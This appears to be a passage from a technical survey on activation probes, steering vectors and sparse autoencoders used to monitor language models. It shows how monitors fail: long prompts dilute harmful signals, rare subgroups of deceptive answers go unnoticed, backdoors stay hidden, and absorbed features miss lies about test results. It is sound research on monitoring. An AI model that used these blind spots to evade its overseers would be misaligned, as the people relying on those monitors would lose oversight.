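The two linear probes give the clearest evidence about pooling, because both learn their weights with mean pooling. At test time, the second replaces the mean with the maximum of a moving average that weights each new score and the previous average equally. With a threshold fitted for the new rule, the share of long attacks missed fell from 99.13% to 1.73%, but false alarms on long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. Kramár and colleagues note that their training procedure suited larger probes better than linear ones. That might explain some of the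 misses on short attacks, but not the rise to 99.13% on long ones.

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, as expected from the dilution arithmetic. This contradicts their description of the probe as prone to false alarms on long prompts.

The 82.14% false-alarm rate of the 20-head MultiMax probe is probably due to the maximum over a text's tokens tending to grow with the text's length. The largest of 1,000 independent values from a standard normal distribution is about 3.2 on average, and the largest of a million is about 4.9. These increases add up over 20 heads, so a threshold fitted to short prompts is too low for long ones.

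Part of the problem was therefore the threshold. The researchers at first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which favours higher thresholds, but raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many attacks. With a weight of 1, the 20-head probe flagged 23.40% of the harmless long prompts and missed 0.87% of the long attacks. But rolling-window attention missed 9.96% of the long attacks, compared with 3.03% at a weight of 5, and the mean-pooled probe missed all of them.

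Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231 prompts, although Kramár and colleagues list 1,718. If 231 is the right number, a probe that missed none could still have a true miss rate of about 1.3%.

Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the dilution problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The long prompts' activations did not fit in the training processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving them in and out. Rolling-window attention avoided this expense and did nearly as well, with a weighted error of 2.64% over all tests, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts.

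No rule was best on every test. The moving average missed 5.41% of the attacks in which the request became harmful only after several turns, but it also flagged 75.41% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Rolling-window attention missed 26.25% and flagged 11.48%.

### Signals spread across the whole text

The long Gemini prompts contain a short harmful passage surrounded by irrelevant code. For properties that depend on the whole text, the mean can be much better than the maximum. Suppose token scores average 0.3 higher in one class of texts than in the other, and vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. In texts of 100 tokens, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the classes are three standard deviations apart. The maximum is also 0.3 higher on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.43.

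AUROC, a common measure of how well scores separate two classes, is the chance that a random text from the positive class scores higher than a random text from the negative class. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In this example, it is about 0.98 for the mean, 0.7 for the maximum and 0.58 for the last token.

McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained probes to detect high-stakes interactions, in which, judging from the text, significant harm could follow. They trained the probes on activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, using about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o, mostly between 20 and 200 words long. They then tested the probes on six other data sets, including medical notes and chatbot conversations, with texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

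Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them. Using only the last token consistently did poorly. The maximum and the rolling window of 40 tokens were usually worse than the best three but came close to them on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that whether a text is high-stakes often depends on context from every token, while individual words may be enough to tell in the medical dialogues. Training may also contribute, because a probe with maximum pooling learns from only one token of each text at each training step.

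Their examples show that attention pooling can still make both kinds of error. The probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the result. In another prompt, "jammer" had a high token score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the text as low-stakes. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary, so dilution can occur even in a one-sentence text.

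A good AUROC can also hide poor performance at the threshold a monitor would use, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many harmless texts. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91 across the test sets, but at a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier.

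### What the last token contains

The last token did poorly in the high-stakes tests, but its activation can contain a lot of information. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors meant to judge whether a case violates a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The paper's own detector scores the last token's activation along a direction built from class averages. On Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, it reached an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 regulatory domains.

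This result depended on the text ending with the case. When it ended with the rule instead, AUROC fell to 0.668. Adding a fixed, compliant-sounding phrase to the end changed the verdict from violation to compliance for 70.8% of the violating cases. A similar phrase moved the score about 1/22 as much when it followed a response of about 1,000 tokens.

The score of 0.952 also overstates what the detector can do. Sadhu and colleagues tested random directions, each at the layer where it worked best, as they had done for their own. The random directions averaged about 0.71. A direction that separates positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914, so a detector can apparently recognise many violations from the tone of the description.

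The detector also did not use the rule. Its AUROC was 0.955 when the researchers deleted the rule, and about the same when they substituted a rule from another domain. They then wrote 200 sets of two rules and two scenarios in which each scenario violated one rule and complied with the other, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone determined the answer. On these sets, the detector scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models, and the best probe trained on them reached 0.670.

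A language model used as a judge scored 0.849 on a sample of these sets when it reasoned step by step, but 0.507 when it had to answer immediately. The problem is therefore solvable, but the activation that a detector reads at the final token, before any reasoning, may contain little of the answer. Pooling over more tokens would help only if some earlier activation contained the relation between rule and case.

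### Which tokens to include

Excluding some tokens before pooling can also reduce dilution. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on Llama-3.1-8B for deception, awareness of high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens in a typical text belonged to the chat template, such as markers for the start and end of a turn. These tokens were the same in both classes and diluted the pooled signal. If their scores do not differ between the classes, a gap of 1 between the classes' average scores on the remaining tokens shrinks to 0.47 in the mean over all tokens. They therefore excluded the template tokens.

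Other tokens reveal the label. In the deception data, a system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, so a probe could separate the classes from that instruction alone. The researchers therefore pooled only over the assistant's reply, which in one example was 7 of 56 tokens. The reply had the same words in both versions, so any difference in its activations came from the earlier instruction. For the high-stakes data, they pooled over every speaker's words, because any speaker can make a conversation high-stakes.

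They found that the best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data. This agrees with the wider evidence, but all their results come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

### Pooling the features of an SAE

Researchers face the same choices when they describe a text by its SAE features instead of a probe's scores. Taking the mean or maximum of each feature's strength over all tokens gives one list of feature strengths for the whole text.

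If a feature has a strength of 8 on three tokens of a 1,000-token text and is inactive elsewhere, its mean is 0.024 and its maximum is 8. A feature with a strength of 0.024 on every token would have the same mean. The maximum preserves the strength but not how often the feature was active.

Mean pooling has one mathematical advantage over max pooling. An SAE rebuilds vectors with a weighted sum, so decoding the mean feature strengths gives the mean of the rebuilt vectors. The maxima may combine one feature from the first token with another from the thousandth, and the resulting vector may not resemble any activation the model produced. A pooled list with both "malware" and "request for instructions" therefore doesn't show whether the two features were ever active on the same token.

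Maximum pooling can also make the list of active features very long. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, up to 300 features are active on an average token, so a text of 1,000 tokens can have almost 300,000 active feature values, and thousands of different features might appear at least once. Some will be active by mistake, and longer texts will have more of these mistakes, as they do with a probe's maximum score. McKenzie and colleagues used raw activations instead of SAE features partly because earlier work had questioned how reliable the features are for monitoring.

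### An automated search for better rules

Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far. The search started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. An early result resembled MultiMax but gave each head a learned weight. The final design combines the maximum and minimum of each learned quantity over the text, so it can use the strongest evidence for and against an attack.

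The final design missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of long harmless prompts, rates close to those of rolling-window attention. Its training data contained no long prompts, but the search used some to evaluate candidate designs, so the result is weaker evidence that a probe developed only on short texts can generalise to long ones.

### Choosing a rule for a signal

The choice of rule matters less when a probe is applied to texts that resemble its training texts. Kramár and colleagues compared their probes on 12 public data sets, using Gemma-2 9B and the same kind of text for training and testing. Attention pooling had a slightly higher median AUROC than MultiMax and the rolling window, with differences of about 0.005. The large failures occurred when the prompts became much longer.

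| Where the evidence is | Suitable pooling | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence on most tokens | Mean, softmax or attention | Irrelevant text dilutes the signal |
| A short passage anywhere in a long text | Rolling window, with attention inside each window | Evidence scattered over several passages |
| One decisive token or a rare feature | Maximum, with a threshold set on texts of full length | More false alarms in longer texts |
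| Information the model carries forward to the end | Last token, in a fixed format | The final words can change the score |

A researcher who doesn't know where in the text the evidence will be could run several rules side by side, since most of the computation goes into the activations, which the rules share. If any rule can raise an alarm, their false alarms add up, so the thresholds must allow for this.

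Some monitors use a probe and send the uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues combined rolling-window attention with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received about 8% of prompts. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Sending uncertain cases to a language model can't compensate for a badly chosen pooling rule, because a diluted attack doesn't get an uncertain score. In the worked example, a million-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens has a mean of almost exactly −1, the same as a harmless prompt, so the monitor would let it through without asking the language model.

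## Averaging over examples: differences of means

Pooling reduces each text to one vector. The difference of means is the average vector for texts with a trait, such as flattery, minus the average for texts without it. This direction represents the trait. Researchers use such directions to monitor models, change their behaviour and find out what a model learned in its latest round of training. Averaging removes whatever varies from text to text, which can include rare cases as well as noise.

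### From two sets of answers to one direction

Chen and colleagues automated the procedure in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

1. Write instructions that tell the model to show the trait, and others that tell it to do the opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Twenty questions and five phrasings of an instruction give 100 answers.
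3. Have another language model score every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fall short on either.
4. Average one layer's activations over the tokens of each remaining answer.
5. Average these vectors over the answers with the trait (μ⁺) and over those without it (μ⁻), and subtract: v = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The researcher reads the trait in a new answer with activation x by computing the dot product v·x. The researcher can also shift the trait by adding αv to the layer's activations while the model generates text, which is called steering. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

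Suppose a layer has two units, and the mean activation is (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for ordinary ones. Then v is (2, 0). The midpoint between the means scores 4, so a new answer at (2.5, 4), which scores 5, is on the flattering side. Adding v to every ordinary answer moves their mean to the flattering mean but doesn't change how they are spread around it.

Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, often finds a different direction from the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why with an example in which the direction for truth overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from the unrelated feature, which helps separate the classes but means the direction no longer represents truth. The difference of means still points along the truth direction, provided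 the unrelated feature is equally common in both classes. In their tests on LLaMA-2 models, difference-of-means probes classified statements about as accurately as other probes, and their directions had more influence on the models' answers.

### When the class means are equal

*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, proves that no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A linear predictor computes b + Wx from an activation x. A loss function, which measures how bad predictions are, is convex if the loss at an average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex.

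One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which implies that within each class the average loss is at least the loss at the average prediction. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, this prediction is the same for every class, so a constant predictor that always outputs it has an average loss no higher than the linear predictor's.

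For the other half, suppose the means of two classes differ by δ, and a share p of the examples is in the positive class. At the best constant guess, where all weights are zero, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ. This isn't zero, so a small step along δ lowers the loss, and a linear predictor can beat the constant.

The theorem also shows that a researcher can erase a concept from a model's activations, so that no linear predictor can recover it in this sense, only by making the class means equal. Belrose and colleagues derive the edit that equalizes the means with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. With two classes, this edit rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction and then removes a single direction.

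Two classes can be perfectly separable even when their means are equal. Let class A contain (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B contain (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both means are (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and there is nothing to erase. Yet the product of the coordinates is 1 for every point in A and −1 for every point in B. The next layer of a network could separate the classes with just two neurons, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals 2 for class A and 0 for class B.

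The four points also show why the theorem needs convex losses. The rule "answer A if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" is right on three of the four points, while a constant guess is right on two. The share of wrong answers is not a convex loss, so a linear classifier can beat a constant guess on accuracy even when the means are equal.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC. Suppose 90% of class A scores 1 and 10% scores −9, while 90% of class B scores −1 and 10% scores 9. Both means are zero because the few large scores in each class cancel the many small ones, but a random member of A outscores a random member of B 81% of the time.

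The paper also distinguishes a condition that holds over the whole data set from one that holds within each group of a task. In the four-point example, suppose x₂ is the label of some task. Among the points with x₂ = 1, class A is at x₁ = 1 and class B is at x₁ = −1, so a linear classifier can separate the classes without error within this group.

### A worst case over concepts

Belrose also argued, in a post for the research group EleutherAI, that the difference of means is the safest direction for steering when the researcher's labels are imperfect. For instance, the labels might record what people believe to be true, while the model uses a slightly different concept. The argument assumes that an unknown linear predictor, β·x + α, predicts the model's own concept from its activations x, and that this predictor has a lower loss on the researcher's labels than any constant guess. The loss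 must be convex and must never rise when a prediction moves towards the correct label.

Under these assumptions β·δ must be positive, by much the same proof as before. Adding a positive multiple of δ to an activation therefore raises the predictor's output, whatever β is. No other direction has this guarantee. Suppose δ is (2, 0) and β is either (1, 3) or (1, −3), so that β·δ is 2 in both cases. Moving one unit along δ raises the output by 1 for either β. Moving one unit along (0.8, 0.6) raises it by 2.6 if β is (1, 3) but lowers it by 1 if β is (1, −3).

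The guarantee covers only the sign of the change. If β·δ is tiny, the edit may have almost none of the intended effect. It may also change other properties of the model. The worst case is taken over possible concepts, not over inputs. A linear predictor's output changes by the same amount on every input, but the later layers of a language model aren't linear, so the effect on behaviour can differ from one prompt to another.

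### Traits that averages can find

Persona vectors have been useful in several models. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues used them to predict and control personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small, specialised data set.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) at 17 points during the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, though humour barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model. Results were similar in Apertus-8B.

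The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so different directions can produce the same trait. This fits Belrose's argument that any direction with a positive dot product with β moves the output the right way. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a vector matches the model's own representation.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), the broadest survey so far, extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. It classed a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly and steering added little, steerable if steering raised a low score by at least 10 points out of 100, and intractable if the method failed.

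| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy responded most to steering. Traits such as resourcefulness and collaboration were already high in both models. gpt-oss-20b assigned the scores, so it graded its own answers in half of the survey. Zeng and colleagues compared this judge with another on three traits and found similar trends.

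One of the six intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b was "evil". The model refused to write any evil answers, so there were none to average. A vector from a fine-tuned variant could still steer the original model towards the trait, but a researcher using only the standard procedure could have concluded that the model had no such direction. The same difficulty applies to any behaviour that a model conceals from its testers.

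### Traces of fine-tuning

Comparing means can also reveal what changed between two versions of a model, even if the researcher doesn't know which trait to look for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning data. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across samples.

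They then used two methods to interpret the averages. One inserts the average difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat a token, and records which tokens the model predicts. The other adds the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, the first method produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the second turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cats.

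Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, and some hid a secret word. An AI agent had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning, with or without access to the activation differences, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had identified the broad topic.

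| Information available to the agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method works because narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations in much the same way on every text. When Minder and colleagues undid the shift along the average difference, three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text. The shift therefore seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by giving cake-related words a higher probability in every context.

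More varied training removes much of this signal. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one model, the added text also made the false facts harder to learn, which may explain some of the lost signal. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to diagnose and may be poor stand-ins for models with naturally acquired faults.

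A backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, would be harder to find this way. A rare trigger would probably be missing from a sample of 10,000 texts, and the average could then reveal the backdoor only if training had also changed the model's representations of ordinary text.

Several projects extend the method. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies it to backdoors, and estimates how the average difference would affect the model's final layer before translating it into tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the difference in words for each prompt and token position separately, which could preserve details that an average loses. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output scores instead of their activations. It also reports a set of auditing exercises in which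 teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a model, and some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

### Subgroups that the mean outvotes

Suppose 95% of a model's deceptive answers shift its activations by +1 along some direction, while the other 5% shift them by −4. Honest answers stay at 0. The mean shift is 0.95 − 0.2 = +0.75, so a monitor based on it would treat positive values as signs of deception and score the 5% as more honest than the honest answers. Steering against deception by subtracting the mean shift would move those answers further in the wrong direction, to −4.75. If they made up 20% of the deceptive answers, the mean shift would be 0, the same as for honest answers.

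In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan and colleagues found that steering moved many inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended, including almost half of the inputs in many of the worst data sets. Much of the variation in steering's effect came from irrelevant details of how a question presented the desired answer. Steering can therefore have a positive average effect and still be harmful on a large share of inputs.

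Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for ways to predict such failures. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour. The steering vector is the mean, over questions, of the difference between the activations for the two answers. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

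If every individual difference has length 1, the length of the mean difference equals the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the mean. If the mean has length 0.2, the differences mostly cancel. But a long mean doesn't rule out a rare subgroup. If 99% of the differences are identical and 1% point the opposite way, the mean has length 0.98.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) warns that a difference of means may also encode topic, writing style or length if these aren't balanced between the two sets of texts. If the honest answers in a sample are mostly shorter than the dishonest ones, the direction for honesty will partly encode shortness. The paper proposes comparing the target with several other classes at once and suppressing variation that they all share.

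### Directions that do not transfer

A direction can separate two classes well in one data set and fail in another that seems to involve the same concept. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of LLaMA-2 models on several sets of simple true and false statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In one layer of that model, the direction for statements about city locations was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations, such as "The city of Paris is not in France".

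They suggest that a second feature, such as a close association between two words, might explain this. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, and the plain statement linking them is true while its negation is false. Suppose truth adds 1 to one coordinate and association adds 2 to another. The difference between true and false is then (1, 2) for plain statements and (1, −2) for negations. The dot product of these differences is 1 − 4 = −3, so a probe based on the plain statements would score true negations below false ones. If association adds only 1, the dot product is zero and the probe would not separate true negations from false ones.

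With equal numbers of both kinds, the difference is (1, 0), the direction for truth alone. But the researcher has to know which second feature to balance. Balancing may matter less in larger models, since in the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along a common direction for both "larger" and "smaller" statements.

Some directions transfer well. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors in mathematics whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple probes could still recover the correct answer from the activations, even for harder problems.

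### The argument for starting from the top

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should study directions like these first, instead of building an explanation from neurons and circuits. They call this a top-down approach and compare it to studying the brain through patterns of activity across many neurons. As evidence against a purely circuit-based account, they cite experiments in which networks kept working after researchers removed whole layers.

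Their main method differs slightly from a difference of means. They collect activations for pairs of contrasting examples, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and take the first principal component of the differences. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, three LLaMA-2 chat models chose the correct answer 32.3% of the time on average under standard scoring. Choosing the answer with the highest score along a truthfulness direction raised this average to between 56.8% and 60.7%, depending on the examples used to find the direction.

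Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often give answers they represent internally as false. But prompting the models to rate each answer's truthfulness, without reading any activations, scored 47.2%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this prompt scored 50.3% and the directions scored between 49.6% and 54.2%, so reading the activations added little there.

They also found that a fixed direction controlled a model less effectively than a contrast vector, which comes from running the current input with two opposite prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The contrast vector can vary from one input to the next, and averaging over examples removes this variation.

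Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, and Hiscott make a broader case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone can compress a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They also cite poor practical results, noting that Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

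Researchers who want mechanisms reply that complexity is a reason for more effort. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed. The comparison with weather is also imperfect, because a researcher can set any activation in a network and run it again, while a meteorologist can't do the same with a molecule in the atmosphere. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, adds that some decisions must by law be explainable. A score along a direction can show that a trait is present, but not why the model made a decision.

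Hendrycks and Hiscott also object that a compressed explanation loses the edge cases, where many risks arise. The objection applies at least as strongly to their own approach, because a difference of means compresses a trait into a single vector. They answer that engineers can set safety objectives and test whether a model's representations meet them without knowing the mechanism. Such tests can show that a direction is useful on the inputs tried, but predicting when it will fail on other inputs requires some account of what later layers do with it.

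*Where is the Mind?* hypothesizes that a persona vector acts as a gateway to many circuits already in the model's weights, and that fine-tuning makes these circuits accessible by shifting activations along the vector. If so, a researcher could use the direction to detect that a family of behaviours had become more likely, but would have to study the circuits to learn what those behaviours were and which inputs would trigger them.

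## Grouping learned features into broader concepts

A researcher has to name a trait before building a persona vector for it. SAEs learn features without this step, but they produce thousands or millions of them, too many to examine one at a time. Researchers therefore group the features into broader concepts, or train an SAE that arranges its own features from general to specific. With either approach, a general concept can miss cases that it seems to cover.

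### Dictionary size as a resolution setting

For an SAE with m features, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ),

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of the activation vector x, f₁ to fₘ are the feature strengths, and λ sets the cost of using features. Some SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep the k strongest features, setting the rest to zero. The researcher also chooses m, the dictionary size, which works like a resolution setting. A small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for full stops, question marks and commas. Researchers call this feature splitting.

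*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of dictionary size by training SAEs of different sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 Small.

| Features in the dictionary | Average number active per token | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |

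Once the dictionary has at least 3,072 features, enlarging it barely changes the number of features active on each token, but those features become more specific. Making the dictionary 64 times larger removed only 56% of the error.

A larger dictionary also contains information that the smaller one lacks, so it is more than a finer-grained version of the smaller one. Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 768 features and added features to it, one at a time, from an SAE with 1,536. Features that pointed in a similar direction to an existing one usually increased the error, because the combined SAE represented the same thing twice. Features with no close match usually reduced it. By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 features were new. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's average error was 3.29 when this feature was active and 2.70 when it wasn't.

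The penalty also favours SAEs that merge independent concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square, while an SAE with nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. The second SAE has a lower penalty but no feature for "blue", so a researcher looking for blue has to know which three features to add up. Leask and colleagues conclude that no SAE size is likely to give a complete list of basic features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

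### General features with gaps

Sometimes the general feature remains but stops firing in certain cases. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Their main example uses a feature for tokens that start with S and another for the word "short".

Suppose the first coordinate of an activation, x₁, is 1 if a token starts with S, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the token is "short". The activation is (1, 1) for "short" and (1, 0) for other S-words. An SAE could represent "short" with two features of strength 1, one for each coordinate. It could instead use a general feature with strength ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and direction (1, 0), and a specific feature with strength ReLU(x₂) and direction (1, 1). On "short", the general feature is 0 and the specific feature reconstructs the whole vector. Both versions have zero error, but the second reduces the total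 strength from 2 to 1. If the SAE requires every direction to have length 1, the specific feature needs a strength of √2, about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

Absorption can also be partial. If the specific feature has the direction (δ, 1), with δ between 0 and 1, the general feature needs a strength of only 1 − δ on "short". The two strengths add up to 2 − δ and still reproduce the vector exactly. Chanin and colleagues use this calculation to prove that, when a specific feature never occurs without a general one, more absorption always lowers the loss. In a test on artificial data, absorption occurred even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general feature's strength was 1.00 when it occurred alone but 0.67 when both were present.

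The example with "short" comes from an SAE for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected, with a maximum of 1.) This feature didn't fire on "short", but a feature for variants of that word did. The second feature's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the direction for S as the first's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting the second feature made the model much less inclined to give S as the first letter. The deletion had no significant effect if the researchers removed the S component from the feature's direction beforehand.

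Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. They think their measure probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where the general feature fires weakly or where several specific features together replace it.

Absorption is a serious weakness in a monitor. Suppose the monitor relies on a general deception feature, and the SAE also has a feature for lying about test results. If the specific feature has absorbed the general one, the monitor misses every lie about test results, however blatant. The unit in the first section was easy to miss because it rarely fired, but absorption affects cases common enough to have their own feature.

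The SAE as a whole still contains the missing information. In the example with "short", the rebuilt vector is exact, so a probe applied to it would detect the S. But a researcher who starts from the general feature can recover all of the missing information only by finding every specific feature that has absorbed part of it.

### Clustering by direction or co-activation

A simple way to repair a split concept is to cluster its features and treat each cluster as one concept. The researcher can group features that point in similar directions or are often active together, and use the sum or maximum of their strengths as the strength of the concept. Both the sum and the maximum hide which feature was active. A sum can also be the same for one strong feature as for several weak ones.

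The similarity between two features' directions often matches how similarly they fire. For pairs of GPT-2 features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, Leask and colleagues found that cosine similarity explained 87% of the variance in how similarly the features fired.

Absorption is an exception. In the two-coordinate example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so clustering by direction could join the two features and close the gap. Clustering by co-activation would keep them apart because they never fire together. In the Gemma SAE, even clustering by direction would probably fail, because the feature for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a probe learned for S.

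*Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that groups activations without an SAE. The method averages a layer's activations over all occurrences of a word and keeps only the units that stay within a fixed distance of their mean on every occurrence. It recognises the word in new text when the activations of these units are no further from the average than the largest deviation in the sample. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the network represents the word differently in different contexts, the average can blur these versions together.

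### SAEs trained on other SAEs

A second SAE can also do the grouping. Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE, treating each direction as a data point. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used an average of four to rebuild each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

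Each original direction thus becomes a weighted sum of a few broader ones. The sums explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so they omit nearly half of the variation among the original features. One advantage is that training counts each feature once, however often it fires, so a feature that fires on one token in a million influences the grouping as much as one that fires on every page, provided the first dictionary includes it.

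In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) train both levels together on models that process images and text. The second level might group "truck" and "jeep" under "vehicle". To save computation, they train it only on features active in the current batch, so rare features influence it less than they would a meta-SAE. They report more coherent groups than earlier methods produce, and say that researchers can steer a model by changing a whole group at once.

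Zhao and colleagues also explain why they don't apply the second SAE to the first one's feature strengths. Suppose the first SAE allows any six features to be active at once and the second allows only two. They prove that if the dictionary is large enough, and there is a limit on how much the second SAE's decoder can amplify small differences, the second SAE can't accurately rebuild every possible pattern of strengths. The proof concerns the worst case over all combinations of six features. Real images might use few of these combinations, so it doesn't show that the method fails on average.

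### General features that have to work alone

Another approach changes the training so that general features have no reason to develop gaps. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divide a dictionary into nested parts, like Russian dolls. If x̂ₘ is the vector rebuilt from only the first m features, the training loss includes

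‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + …, with m₁ < m₂ < ….

In the example with "short", suppose the smallest part contains only the general feature. If the specific feature has absorbed it, the smallest part rebuilds (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If the general feature still fires, the result is (1, 0) and the error is 1. Absorption now increases the smallest part's error by 1, which can outweigh the reduction in total strength.

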